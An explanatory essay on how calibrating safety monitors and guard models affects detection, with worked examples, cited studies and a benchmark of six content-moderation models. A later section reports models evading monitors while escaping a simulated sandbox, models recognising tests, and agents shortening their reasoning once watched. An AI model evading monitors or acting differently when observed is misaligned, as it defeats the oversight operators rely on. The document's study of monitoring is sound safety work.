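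In simulations where they knew Q, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Giving the classifier a second input variable substantially reduced the grouping loss. Recalibration can also increase the loss, because C has to be estimated. In their test on real credit data, it cut the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63.

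### A threshold that stays put

The proof compares whole ROC curves, but an operator runs a classifier at one threshold. If the threshold stays at 0.5 while recalibration moves the scores, the set of flagged cases changes.

Take the equal-variance normal model with a d′ of 2, and suppose that developers calibrated the classifier on data that were half harmful. A score of 0.5 then lies midway between the harmless and harmful averages. Now suppose that only one case in 1,000 is harmful in use, and the developers correct for the new base rate by subtracting 6.9 from every logit. In a million cases, 1,000 of them harmful, the results with a threshold of 0.5 are:

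| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 84% | 16% | 841 | about 158,500 |
| After the correction | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 7 | 4 |

The correction made the probabilities right but nearly eliminated detection at the threshold of 0.5. The ROC curve is the same in both rows, with an AUROC of 0.92. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 after the correction restores the first row exactly.

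Recalibration can also appear to improve detection. Recalibrated Detector B gives scores of 40% and 4.7%, so a threshold of 50% flags nothing. If the base rate rises to 50%, the corrected scores are 86% and 31%, and the same threshold catches 60% of deceptive transcripts with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A study that reported only detection at the 50% threshold would credit recalibration with a gain of 60 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 20% on the old scores gives the same detection and false-alarm rates.

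This effect can change the results of studies that compare accuracy before and after calibration, because accuracy depends on the cut-off. Opitz examined it for judges of generated text by fitting logistic and isotonic calibration and varying the kind of text used for calibration. A logistic curve fitted to summaries and one fitted to dialogues can put the cut-off in different places, although both leave the order of cases unchanged. A fair test of whether calibration improved detection compares detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

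### Scores in the wrong order

A recalibration map that can reorder cases can improve detection if higher scores do not always mean a higher chance of harm. The simplest example is a probe with a reversed sign and an AUROC of 0.2. Multiplying its score by −1 raises the AUROC to 0.8. The probe already contained the information, but the operator was flagging high scores when low scores indicated harm.

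A less obvious case arises when harmful inputs get extreme scores in both directions. Let harmless scores be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A very high score and a very low one are then equally strong evidence of harm, and the likelihood ratio depends only on the distance from zero:

L(s) = (1/3) × e^(4s²/9)

A threshold on the raw score flags only inputs at one end of the score range. If the calibration map can fall and then rise, as in quadratic scaling, a threshold on the calibrated score can flag inputs at both ends. Isotonic regression fits a map that never decreases, so it can only flatten the falling part.

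| Method | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the raw score | 0.50 | 22% |
| Isotonic regression with unlimited data | 0.63 | 22% |
| Any map that rises with distance from zero | 0.80 | 39% |

Detection rises from 22% to 39% at the same false-alarm rate. No function of this score can detect more at that rate, because the map in the last row already ranks cases by their likelihood ratios.

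The shape of the ROC curve can show whether such a gain is available. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) proves that the curve is concave (it never bends upwards) exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. A dent in the curve therefore marks a range of scores where the order is wrong, though in a small sample it may be noise.

### Isotonic regression and the convex hull

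Isotonic regression fills in these dents. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) proved in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that, on the calibration set, the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original curve, which is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. AUROC on the calibration set can therefore rise but not fall.

The proof uses a different plot, in which the cases are sorted by score and each point shows the number of cases so far on the horizontal axis and the number of harmful cases so far on the vertical axis. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the highest convex curve that lies on or below these points, and the slopes of that curve are the recalibrated scores. Rescaling and flipping the axes turns the plot into the ROC plot, and the convex curve below the points becomes the hull above them.

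The eight-case example from the previous section shows what happens. With four harmful and four harmless cases, the original scores allow these operating points, among others:

| Flag scores from | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | On the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.70 | 25% | 50% | No |
| 0.55 | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| 0.40 | 50% | 75% | No |
| 0.35 | 75% | 75% | No |
| 0.20 | 75% | 100% | Yes |

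Isotonic regression merges the score 0.55 with 0.70, and 0.20 with 0.35 and 0.40. This removes the three thresholds below the hull and joins the remaining ones with straight lines, which raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84. Every corner of the new curve corresponds to a threshold on the original score. The points between corners come from flagging tied cases at random, and an operator could reach them with the original scores by switching at random between the thresholds 0.80 and 0.55, or between 0.55 and 0.20.

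*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression never increases the total loss from misses and false alarms on the data used to fit it, provided the operator uses the threshold that would be right for calibrated probabilities. Part of any reduction can come from moving the operating point, as with the fixed threshold of 0.5.

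Neither guarantee extends to new cases. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) calls it well known that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm optimises AUROC, but ties that appear to correct the ranking on the calibration set may give equal scores to new cases that the original score had ranked correctly.

### Confidence in the verdict

Recalibration can also appear to improve the ranking because the evaluation ranks something else. Consider a guard model that gives one output a 0.9 chance of harm and another 0.2. Its verdicts are "unsafe" with confidence 0.9 and "safe" with confidence 0.8. Now suppose Platt scaling lowers every logit by 2:

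| | Chance of harm | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output, before | 0.90 | Unsafe | 0.90 |
| Second output, before | 0.20 | Safe | 0.80 |
| First output, after | 0.55 | Unsafe | 0.55 |
| Second output, after | 0.03 | Safe | 0.97 |

The first output still has the higher chance of harm, and both verdicts are unchanged. But confidence was higher for the first verdict and is now higher for the second. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it falls as p rises to 0.5 and then rises again. An intercept shifts scores relative to 0.5, so it can change how outputs rank by confidence without changing how they rank by chance of harm. Temperature scaling has no intercept and, with two classes, leaves both rankings unchanged.

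The effect on a study's results can be large. Suppose the guard model gives 0.9 to 100 outputs, 55 of them harmful, and 0.2 to another 100, three of them harmful. Recalibration changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.03, which match the rates of harm in the two groups. The model makes 48 wrong verdicts, 45 of them on the first group. Its confidence is higher for the first group before recalibration and for the second group afterwards, so the AUROC of its confidence for separating correct verdicts from wrong ones rises from 0.21 to 0.79. The AUROC for harm stays at 0.82.

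A reviewer who checks the 100 least confident verdicts would find three mistakes before recalibration and 45 after it. This helps operators who send doubtful verdicts to a person to find the classifier's errors, but recalibration identifies no harmful output that a threshold on the original harm score would have missed at the same false-alarm rate. The operator could also have chosen the same 100 cases without recalibrating, by selecting every output that scored 0.9.

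### Temperature scaling with several classes

Some guard models choose among more than two classes, such as "safe", "violence" and "fraud". The classifier's confidence is then the probability of its top class, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) writes, after temperature scaling, as

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(−Δⱼ/T))

where Δⱼ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class j, and the sum runs over all the other classes. With two classes there is a single gap, so a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more, the number of close rivals matters too, and it matters more as T rises.

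Suppose one input has logits of 2, 1 and a value low enough to ignore, and another has logits of 2, 0 and 0.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, very low | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

At T = 1, the second input ranks higher because both competing classes are two units behind the top class. At T = 4, those gaps matter much less, and having two competing classes lowers confidence more than having one. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes, in which the order is A, B, C at T = 1, but B, A, C at T = 0.3 and A, C, B at T = 3.

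This doesn't contradict the proof, because temperature scaling here works on the whole list of logits. The top-class confidences before and after a temperature change are each a single number computed from that list, and neither is a function of the other. The full list limits how well any score computed from it can detect, and changing the temperature may bring the confidence closer to that limit or further from it.

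The gains can be useful when a system uses confidence to decide which answers to accept. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) chooses the temperature that best ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones, instead of the one with the lowest log loss. It doesn't use temperature for two other confidence measures, the top logit and the gap between the two highest logits, because dividing all logits by the same T doesn't change how either measure ranks predictions.

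The effect appears small in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three neural networks that sort images into 100 classes and can decline to answer when unsure. They measured the gap between each network's accuracy on the answers it gave and that of an ideal ranking that accepts every correct answer first. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left this gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it the most. These experiments are better evidence than the argument in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the effect is tiny because two inputs swap places only at a temperature where their sums are exactly equal. That argument is weak because the equality only marks the moment of the swap, and many pairs may pass through it between T = 1 and the fitted temperature.

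Rabanser and Papernot conclude that closing the gap takes a score that draws on more information about each input.

### A separate map for each group

Suppose a monitor checks two equally common domains, such as coding and customer service, with the same base rate of harmful cases. It separates harmful from harmless cases equally well in both, with a d′ of 2, but its scores in the second domain are all 2 standard deviations higher. The average harmful case in the first domain then scores the same as the average harmless case in the second.

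AUROC on the combined data averages four probabilities. Within either domain, a harmful case outscores a harmless one with probability 0.921. A harmful case from the second domain outscores a harmless case from the first with probability 0.998, but a harmful case from the first outscores a harmless case from the second with probability only 0.5. The combined AUROC is therefore 0.835. Subtracting 2 from every score in the second domain makes all four probabilities 0.921.

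| | Pooled AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.835 | 25% |
| Scores aligned by domain | 0.921 | 37% |

Here detection improves at the same false-alarm rate, although each domain's map is strictly increasing. The maps differ, so the new score is a function g(S, domain) of both the original score and the domain label. With one threshold for all the original scores, nearly all the false alarms come from the second domain, and the monitor catches 48% of harmful cases there but only 2% in the first. An operator who knows the domain could get the same improvement by keeping the original scores and setting the threshold 2 units higher in the second domain.

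Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) found this problem in real scores in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*. They compared 35 methods for predicting when a language model's answers are wrong, using 11,019 saved answers from four sets of questions. On the half of the data kept for confirmation, one method beat another on all four sets in 239 of the 595 pairs. In 66 of those 239 pairs, the winner lost on some mixture of the four sets. Ranking each method's scores separately within each set removed all 66 reversals without changing any AUROC within a set.

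The size of the effect depends on the data. When Movahhedrad and colleagues repeated the analysis for an image classifier on corrupted photographs, aligning the scores gave the same counts of wins and reversals as not aligning them. Many of the language-model reversals also depended on how the evaluation judged correctness.

Replacing scores with ranks within each group makes every group look equally risky, which discards real differences in base rates. Calibrating each group to its own frequencies keeps those differences but can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose two domains are equally common, with harm in 20% of cases in the first and 2% in the second, and the monitor's scores are useless within both. Calibrating each domain separately gives every case in the first a score of 20% and every case in the second a score of 2%. Pooled AUROC rises to 0.73, but AUROC within each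 domain is still 0.5. Reports of a gain from per-group calibration should therefore include AUROC within each group.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration extends the idea from a few separate domains to many overlapping groups. A classifier is multicalibrated if its scores match observed frequencies within every group in a large collection, such as new users, users writing in Spanish, and new users writing in Spanish. The groups depend on features of the input, so a map that enforces multicalibration must use those features as well as the score, which is why it can reduce grouping loss.

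Rabanser and Papernot describe a test that follows from work linking multicalibration to error prediction. A second model is trained to predict, from the input, where the first model will go wrong. If it predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the first model's score is missing usable information.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta applies to hundreds of production models. The method trains an ensemble of small decision trees on the input features and the original score, adds the trees' correction to the score's logit, and repeats with the corrected score as an input. It stops when another round would raise the loss on separate validation data.

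Tax and colleagues compared results with and without the method on one of Meta's machine-learning platforms, in two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 120 | 65 |
| Share with higher AUROC | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| Median change in AUROC | +0.17% | +0.16% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |

AUROC rose for most models, which an increasing function of the score could not have caused. The typical gain was much smaller than the improvement in calibration, but a tenth of the models gained 3.15% or more in the first period. These were production models for many purposes, so the figures do not show how much a safety classifier would gain.

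On a second platform, Tax and colleagues ran live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, and their method did significantly better on 24 of them. They could still calculate exact figures for four recent models, whose areas under the precision-recall curve rose by between 1.4% and 33.4%. Platt scaling uses only the score, while their method also uses the features, so the comparison is partly between a calibration map and a second classifier stacked on the first.

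The benchmark results in the same paper support this reading. On 11 public datasets, all the methods started from the same logistic regression. Isotonic regression, which used only that model's score, lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 1% on average, while the new method raised it by 8.1%. Logistic regression is a simple model and misses many patterns that decision trees can find. Access to features is not enough by itself, since an older multicalibration algorithm that also used them lowered the area by 5%.

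### Calibrating scores before combining them

Many systems combine the results of more than one monitor. Calibrating each monitor's score first can improve detection by the combination, even though it cannot improve detection by any one monitor.

Suppose two monitors make independent errors. One has a d′ of 2, and the other has a d′ of 1 and reports its scores on a scale ten times as wide. Adding the raw scores lets the weaker monitor dominate the total. Calibration converts both scores to log-odds, which puts them on a common scale and gives more weight to the stronger monitor.

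| Score | d′ | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger monitor alone | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Weaker monitor alone | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| Sum of raw scores | 1.19 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Sum of calibrated log-odds | 2.24 | 0.94 | 46% |

Adding the two monitors' raw scores gives much worse detection than the stronger monitor alone, but adding their calibrated log-odds gives better detection than either monitor. In this model, the sum of log-odds is the best possible combination because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and so add on the log scale. If the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, the sum counts the shared evidence twice, and the weights need adjusting.

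The ROC curve of the pair (S₁, S₂) limits detection in this case. Calibration doesn't change either monitor's own curve, but it does change which function of the pair the operator computes. A logistic regression trained on both raw scores would find the same weights without a separate calibration step. The gain over the stronger monitor comes from the other monitor's information, and calibration is one way to use it.

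Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which the average of two scores detects more than either score alone but is less well calibrated. Each score is either 25% or 75%, and all four pairs are equally common. The target is never present when both scores are 25%, always present when both are 75%, and present half the time when they disagree. Each score is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.75. Their average has an AUROC of 0.875, but it is 25% when the target is never present and 75% when it always is. Changing those values to 0% and 100% would calibrate the average perfectly and leave its AUROC at 0.875.

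### The claim in exact form

Let S be the full input to the recalibration map g, whether one score, a list of logits, or a score with a group label. For a fixed target and population, no rule based on g(S) has a higher detection rate at a given false-alarm rate than the best rule based on S.

If the true chance of harm never falls as a score S rises, a threshold on S is already the best rule based on S alone, with random flagging among ties where necessary. Recalibrating S then cannot improve detection at any false-alarm rate. A gain that persists on new data at the same false-alarm rate must come from either correcting the order of the scores or adding information the original score lacked.

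## What calibrated scores are good for, and when they stop being calibrated

Recalibration usually doesn't change the ROC curve, but calibrated scores help an operator choose a point on that curve and estimate the errors that will result. They can often do this without new labels, as long as the traffic resembles the calibration data.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a transcript has a calibrated score s. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − s) × c_FA, where c_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass has an expected cost of s × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

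s > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

This is the likelihood-ratio rule from detection theory in another form. The score already includes the base rate, so the operator needs only the two costs, each measured as how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one. If a review costs $5 and prevents $2,505 of damage when the transcript is deceptive, a false alarm costs $5 and a miss costs $2,500. A miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, so the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

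Flagging a transcript that is 99.8% likely to be honest may seem excessive. But take the equal-variance normal model with a d′ of 2, and suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive:

| Threshold | Deceptive transcripts caught | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 | under 1 | 49,600 |
| 0.2% | 74 | 8,900 | 21,700 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 56,000 | 56,800 |

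The threshold of 0.2% catches 74% of deceptive transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 9%, and no other threshold gives a lower loss. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that calibrating the score and then applying the threshold set by the losses from each type of error gives the highest expected utility of any rule that uses the score alone.

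Moving the threshold on the raw scores can achieve the same result, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the operator still has to find out which raw score corresponds to a 0.2% chance of deception. Calibration is more convenient when the harm from errors varies. A missed deception may do far more harm if the agent can delete a production database than if it only drafts emails, and with calibrated scores the operator can calculate a threshold for each agent.

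Calibrated scores from different classifiers are also comparable. Suppose detectors F and G are both calibrated, and each scores a different set of 1,000 transcripts for the same team of reviewers. The team should first review the 50 transcripts that G scores at 80%, then the 400 that F scores at 25%, then the 950 that G scores at 6.3%. If the scores were uncalibrated, an 80% from G might be weaker evidence than a 25% from F.

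### Estimating losses without labels

Calibrated scores can also be used to estimate how many mistakes a classifier will make on unlabelled cases. Each flagged case with score s adds s to the expected number of catches and 1 − s to the expected false alarms. Each unflagged case with score s adds s to the expected misses.

Recalibrated Detector B gives each of the 150 flagged transcripts a score of 40%, which predicts 60 catches and 90 false alarms. It gives each of the other 850 a score of 4.7%, which predicts 40 misses. All three predictions are correct. The original scores of 90% and 30% would have predicted 135 catches, 15 false alarms and 255 misses. With any classifier, a manager can count the flags to see how many transcripts the team will have to read, but predicting how many of those are deceptive takes calibrated scores.

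Even AUROC can be computed this way, and Tasche calls the result the implied AUC. Weighting each case by s reconstructs the distribution of scores among harmful cases, and weighting by 1 − s reconstructs the distribution among harmless ones. Recalibrated Detector B has an implied AUC of 0.75, the same as its AUC computed from labels.

ICLR Blogposts illustrates the financial value of calibration with a bank that refuses loans above some predicted chance of default. With calibrated predictions, the bank can choose a nearly optimal cut-off before any of its new customers default. It would lend too little if the predictions were too high, or too much if they were too low. A calibrated model with no discrimination is still useful because it correctly predicts that the bank cannot make money.

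The same post separates the two properties with an image classifier that is right on half of its images. The target here is a correct answer, and the system can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Four ways of assigning confidence compare as follows:

| Confidence on each half of the images | Actual accuracy on each half | Calibrated? | Accuracy after declining the less confident half |
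|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 50% on every image | 50% overall | Yes | No less confident half to decline |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

The uncalibrated scores in the last row are as good for choosing which answers to accept as the calibrated ones above them, but they can lead an operator without labels to set the wrong cut-off. An operator who wants 80% accuracy would see an average confidence of 80% across all the images, accept every answer, and get 50% accuracy. A labelled validation set would show that the cut-off should be between 70% and 90%. Calibration is therefore a substitute for labels when setting the cut-off, and an operator who has suitable labels doesn't need it.

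### Costs that recalibration removes

A poorly calibrated score doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure the harm to decisions as regret, the expected loss of a decision rule minus that of the best possible rule. Recalibration removes part of this regret, but removing the rest, called grouping regret, requires a model with more information about each case.

Detector B shows how the split depends on costs. The table below compares the results of using B's original scores, its recalibrated scores and the true probabilities Q. In each case, the operator flags transcripts that score above the cost-based threshold. As before, Q is 90% for the 50 high-scoring transcripts in which a tool log contradicts the agent's report, 15% for the other 100 high-scoring transcripts and 4.7% for the rest. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

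| Cost of one miss | Threshold | Total cost with original scores | With recalibrated scores | With true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 130 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 33% | 170 | 170 | 115 |
| 9 | 10% | 900 | 450 | 450 |

If a miss is as bad as two false alarms, the threshold for flagging a transcript is 33%. Recalibration lowers the detector's 90% scores to 40% and its 30% scores to 4.7%, so no score crosses the threshold and there is no gain, even though the detector's ECE is 0.29. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 10%. All 1,000 transcripts are above it under the original scores, and recalibration halves the total loss by moving the 30% scores below it. A better model would not reduce the loss further, because the transcripts it scores at 90% and 15% should both be flagged.

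For a group of cases with the same score, let C be the observed frequency of harm and t the cost-based threshold. If the score and C fall on opposite sides of t, miscalibration costs

(c_FA + c_miss) × |C − t|

per case, and otherwise it costs nothing. In the last row of the table, the 850 transcripts that B scores at 30% each lose 10 × |0.047 − 0.10|, or 0.53, which adds up to 450.

Grouping regret has no such formula, because it depends on how the true probabilities are spread around the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derived limits for it from C, t and g, the variance of the true probabilities within the group:

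lower limit = (c_FA + c_miss) × max(0, g − V)

upper limit = ½ (c_FA + c_miss) × (√(g + (C − t)²) − |C − t|)

V is the largest variance that could leave every decision unchanged. It equals (1 − C)(C − t) if C is at least t, and C(t − C) otherwise. For Detector B's 150 high-scoring transcripts, g is 0.125. With a threshold of 33%, the limits on the group's total regret are 38 and 66 false alarms, and the actual regret is 55. V shrinks to zero as C approaches t, so hidden differences between cases add the most regret when the calibrated score is close to the threshold.

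Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these quantities on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. Their estimate of the regret from miscalibration explained 88% of the variance in the utility gained from isotonic regression, while ECE predicted that gain very poorly. Their estimate of grouping regret explained about half of the variance in the utility that further training added beyond recalibration. The Brier score and AUROC each explained a tenth or less.

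Isotonic regression also produced larger gains than four other recalibration methods, two of them more recent and more elaborate. Every method that beat it used the input text as well as the score. These methods included stacking, which trains a second classifier on the input and the first classifier's score, and fine-tuning the model's last layer. Stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that work on better recalibration methods often does not improve decisions, and that the effort should go into reducing grouping regret.

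### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a classifier decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence cut-off falls. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

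With a 50% threshold on the chance of deception, Detector A and recalibrated Detector B both label all 1,000 transcripts "not deceptive" and are wrong about 100 of them. Detector A assigns 90% confidence to every verdict, so its risk is 10% at any coverage and its AURC is 0.10. Recalibrated B assigns 95% confidence to 850 verdicts and 60% to the other 150. Sending those 150 to a reviewer lowers the risk on the rest to 4.7%, and B's AURC is 0.051. A perfect ranking, which would give the 100 wrong verdicts the lowest confidence, would have an AURC of 0.005.

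AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the error rate. If only 1% of transcripts were deceptive, Detector A's AURC would fall to 0.01 even though its confidence would still be useless for finding mistakes. A comparison between classifiers with different error rates should therefore also report how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

Operators can use calibrated scores to decide which verdicts to review. If a review costs $5 and always finds the right answer, and any wrong verdict costs $50, the operator should review every verdict with less than 90% confidence. In safety monitoring, misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. When a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, a "not deceptive" verdict is worth reviewing even at 99.7% confidence.

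Guo and colleagues argued for calibration using a similar handover, in which a diagnostic network passes doubtful cases to a doctor. An ICLR Blogposts article objects that such a handover needs discrimination. It cites research in which label smoothing made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though this training method can improve calibration by softening the 0 and 1 labels.

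### When the traffic changes

All of these uses assume that a score of 40% still means a 40% probability. If only the base rate changes, adding a constant to the logit restores calibration, but the operator has to know the new rate. The next table shows what happens when the operator assumes the wrong rate, again with a d′ of 2. Errors are measured in false alarms per 100,000 transcripts, and each miss again counts as 500 false alarms.

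| Base rate assumed | Cost if 1 in 1,000 are deceptive | Cost if 1 in 100 are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21,700 | 137,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 44,200 | 59,600 |

Guessing too low is the worse mistake here. Banks have a similar problem with borrowers whose loans are still outstanding, and Tasche notes that regulation can require them to recalibrate to a deliberately high default rate. A monitor's operator could do the same, though this would mean extra reviews.

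Changes in content are harder to correct. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of harm for each particular input stays the same. Tasche describes this as benign in principle, because a classifier that outputs the true probability for each input needs no adjustment. But a classifier that is merely calibrated can become miscalibrated. For example, one-third of the transcripts that recalibrated Detector B scores at 40% contain a contradiction. Of those, 90% are harmful, compared with 15% of the rest. If a software update raises the share with contradictions to half without changing either rate, 52.5% of the group will be harmful, but the score will still be 40%.

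No recalibration without labels is guaranteed to fix this, because the right correction depends on how the traffic has changed. As Tasche notes, even computing the new probabilities from the old ones requires a strong assumption. The old score must contain all the information that the input carries about the target in the new traffic.

### Misses that the scores do not register

Attackers change traffic on purpose to get low scores. Suppose they move the average score of deceptive transcripts from 2 standard deviations above the honest average to 1. With the base rate still at 1 in 1,000 and the threshold still at 0.2%, the detection rate drops from 74% to 36%. In 100,000 transcripts, misses rise from 26 to 64.

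The method for estimating losses without labels would still predict 26 misses. It adds up the scores of about 91,000 unflagged transcripts, which are nearly all harmless and have an average score of 0.03%. The 64 missed transcripts each score below 0.2%, so they add less than 0.13 to the total. When harm is rare, the predicted number of misses depends almost entirely on harmless traffic and barely changes with what attackers do. Liu and colleagues measured how jailbreaks affect the calibration of real guard models, as the next section describes.

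A new AI model can cause the same problem without an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the post, says some are weakening faster than expected.

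A Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It also depends on both the model's skill at escaping and the monitor's failures, so it is not a miss rate. Still, an operator who had calibrated a monitor on the earlier models would have little reason to trust its scores on the new one.

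### Labels from tests

Real deception is rare and hard to confirm, so developers often take their labelled examples from tests. Test designers may try to provoke deception, which makes it more common in tests than in deployment, so scores calibrated on the tests are too high in deployment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes the scores too low. If deception also looks different in tests than in deployment, the likelihood ratios are wrong, and correcting the base rate will not be enough.

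Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its tests that agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching, which would change the input to any monitor that reads the reasoning.

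A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. An operator correcting scores calibrated on such tests would therefore not know whether to raise or lower them.

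Labels from deployment avoid this problem but usually cover only flagged cases, because those are the ones people review. They can show whether scores above the threshold are too high or too low, but not whether scores below it are, which is where the misses occur. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases as well would fix this, but the sample must be very large when harm is rare. In the example with attackers, 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts would contain an average of 0.3 deceptive ones before the attack and 0.7 after it. Even after the attack, a reviewer who read all 1,000 would have about a 50% chance of finding none.

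## What recalibration changed in measured guard models

Hu recalibrated six language models acting as content moderators. This made their confidence three to six times better calibrated without changing any verdict. The models differed greatly in how much harm they caught, and their calibration predicted those differences poorly.

### One temperature per model

Hu's benchmark has roughly 1,400 items, about 200 from each of seven source datasets, and about half are harmful. The model outputs A to flag an item or B to let it pass, along with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Hu computes a second confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters.

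For this second kind of confidence, Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits:

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1 times |
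| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2 times |

All six temperatures are above 1, so all six models were overconfident. A temperature of 9.0 lowers 99% confidence to 62%, and one of 2.7 lowers it to 85%. Recalibration did not change any model's false-alarm rate, miss rate or ranking of items by confidence, because temperature scaling with two classes never changes these.

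Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE even after the correction. It flagged 85% of harmless items and 92% of harmful ones, so only about 52% of its flags were right. About two-thirds of its few "safe" verdicts were right, but the correction applies a single temperature to both kinds of verdict. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model that reasons before it decides, flagged only 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones. Its ECE was 0.109 without any recalibration. Hu ran it only once, but its verdicts differed from Llama-3.1-8B's in a way that changing the temperature could not produce.

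### Better calibration, seven times the misses

OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest ECE of the six models before recalibration, and by far the highest miss rate. Gemma-2-9B looked worse on calibration and was much better at finding harm:

| | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on all items | 0.127 | 0.168 |
| Miss rate | 54.1% | 7.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.8% | 27.2% |
| Errors among all verdicts | 32.2% | 17.3% |
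| Errors among the more confident half | 24.7% | 8.4% |
| AURC | 0.246 | 0.082 |

OLMo has the lower ECE before temperature scaling, so anyone choosing by ECE would choose it. After scaling, OLMo has the higher ECE (0.048 against 0.037), although that gap is no larger than the variation between splits.

OLMo also raised fewer false alarms, so some of the difference in misses comes from where each model's threshold lies. Under the equal-variance normal model, the miss and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 1.2 for OLMo and 2.0 for Gemma. These figures are rough because the rates average over very different datasets, but they suggest that OLMo would still miss more than Gemma at the same false-alarm rate.

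OLMo's AURC is higher partly because it makes more errors, but its confidence scores also separate errors from correct verdicts less well. Setting aside the less confident half of the verdicts halves Gemma's error rate but lowers OLMo's by less than a quarter. A perfect ranking would leave no errors in the confident half for either model. OLMo's confidence is especially hard to compare across datasets. When Hu selected the more confident half within each dataset separately, OLMo's error rate fell to 19.3%.

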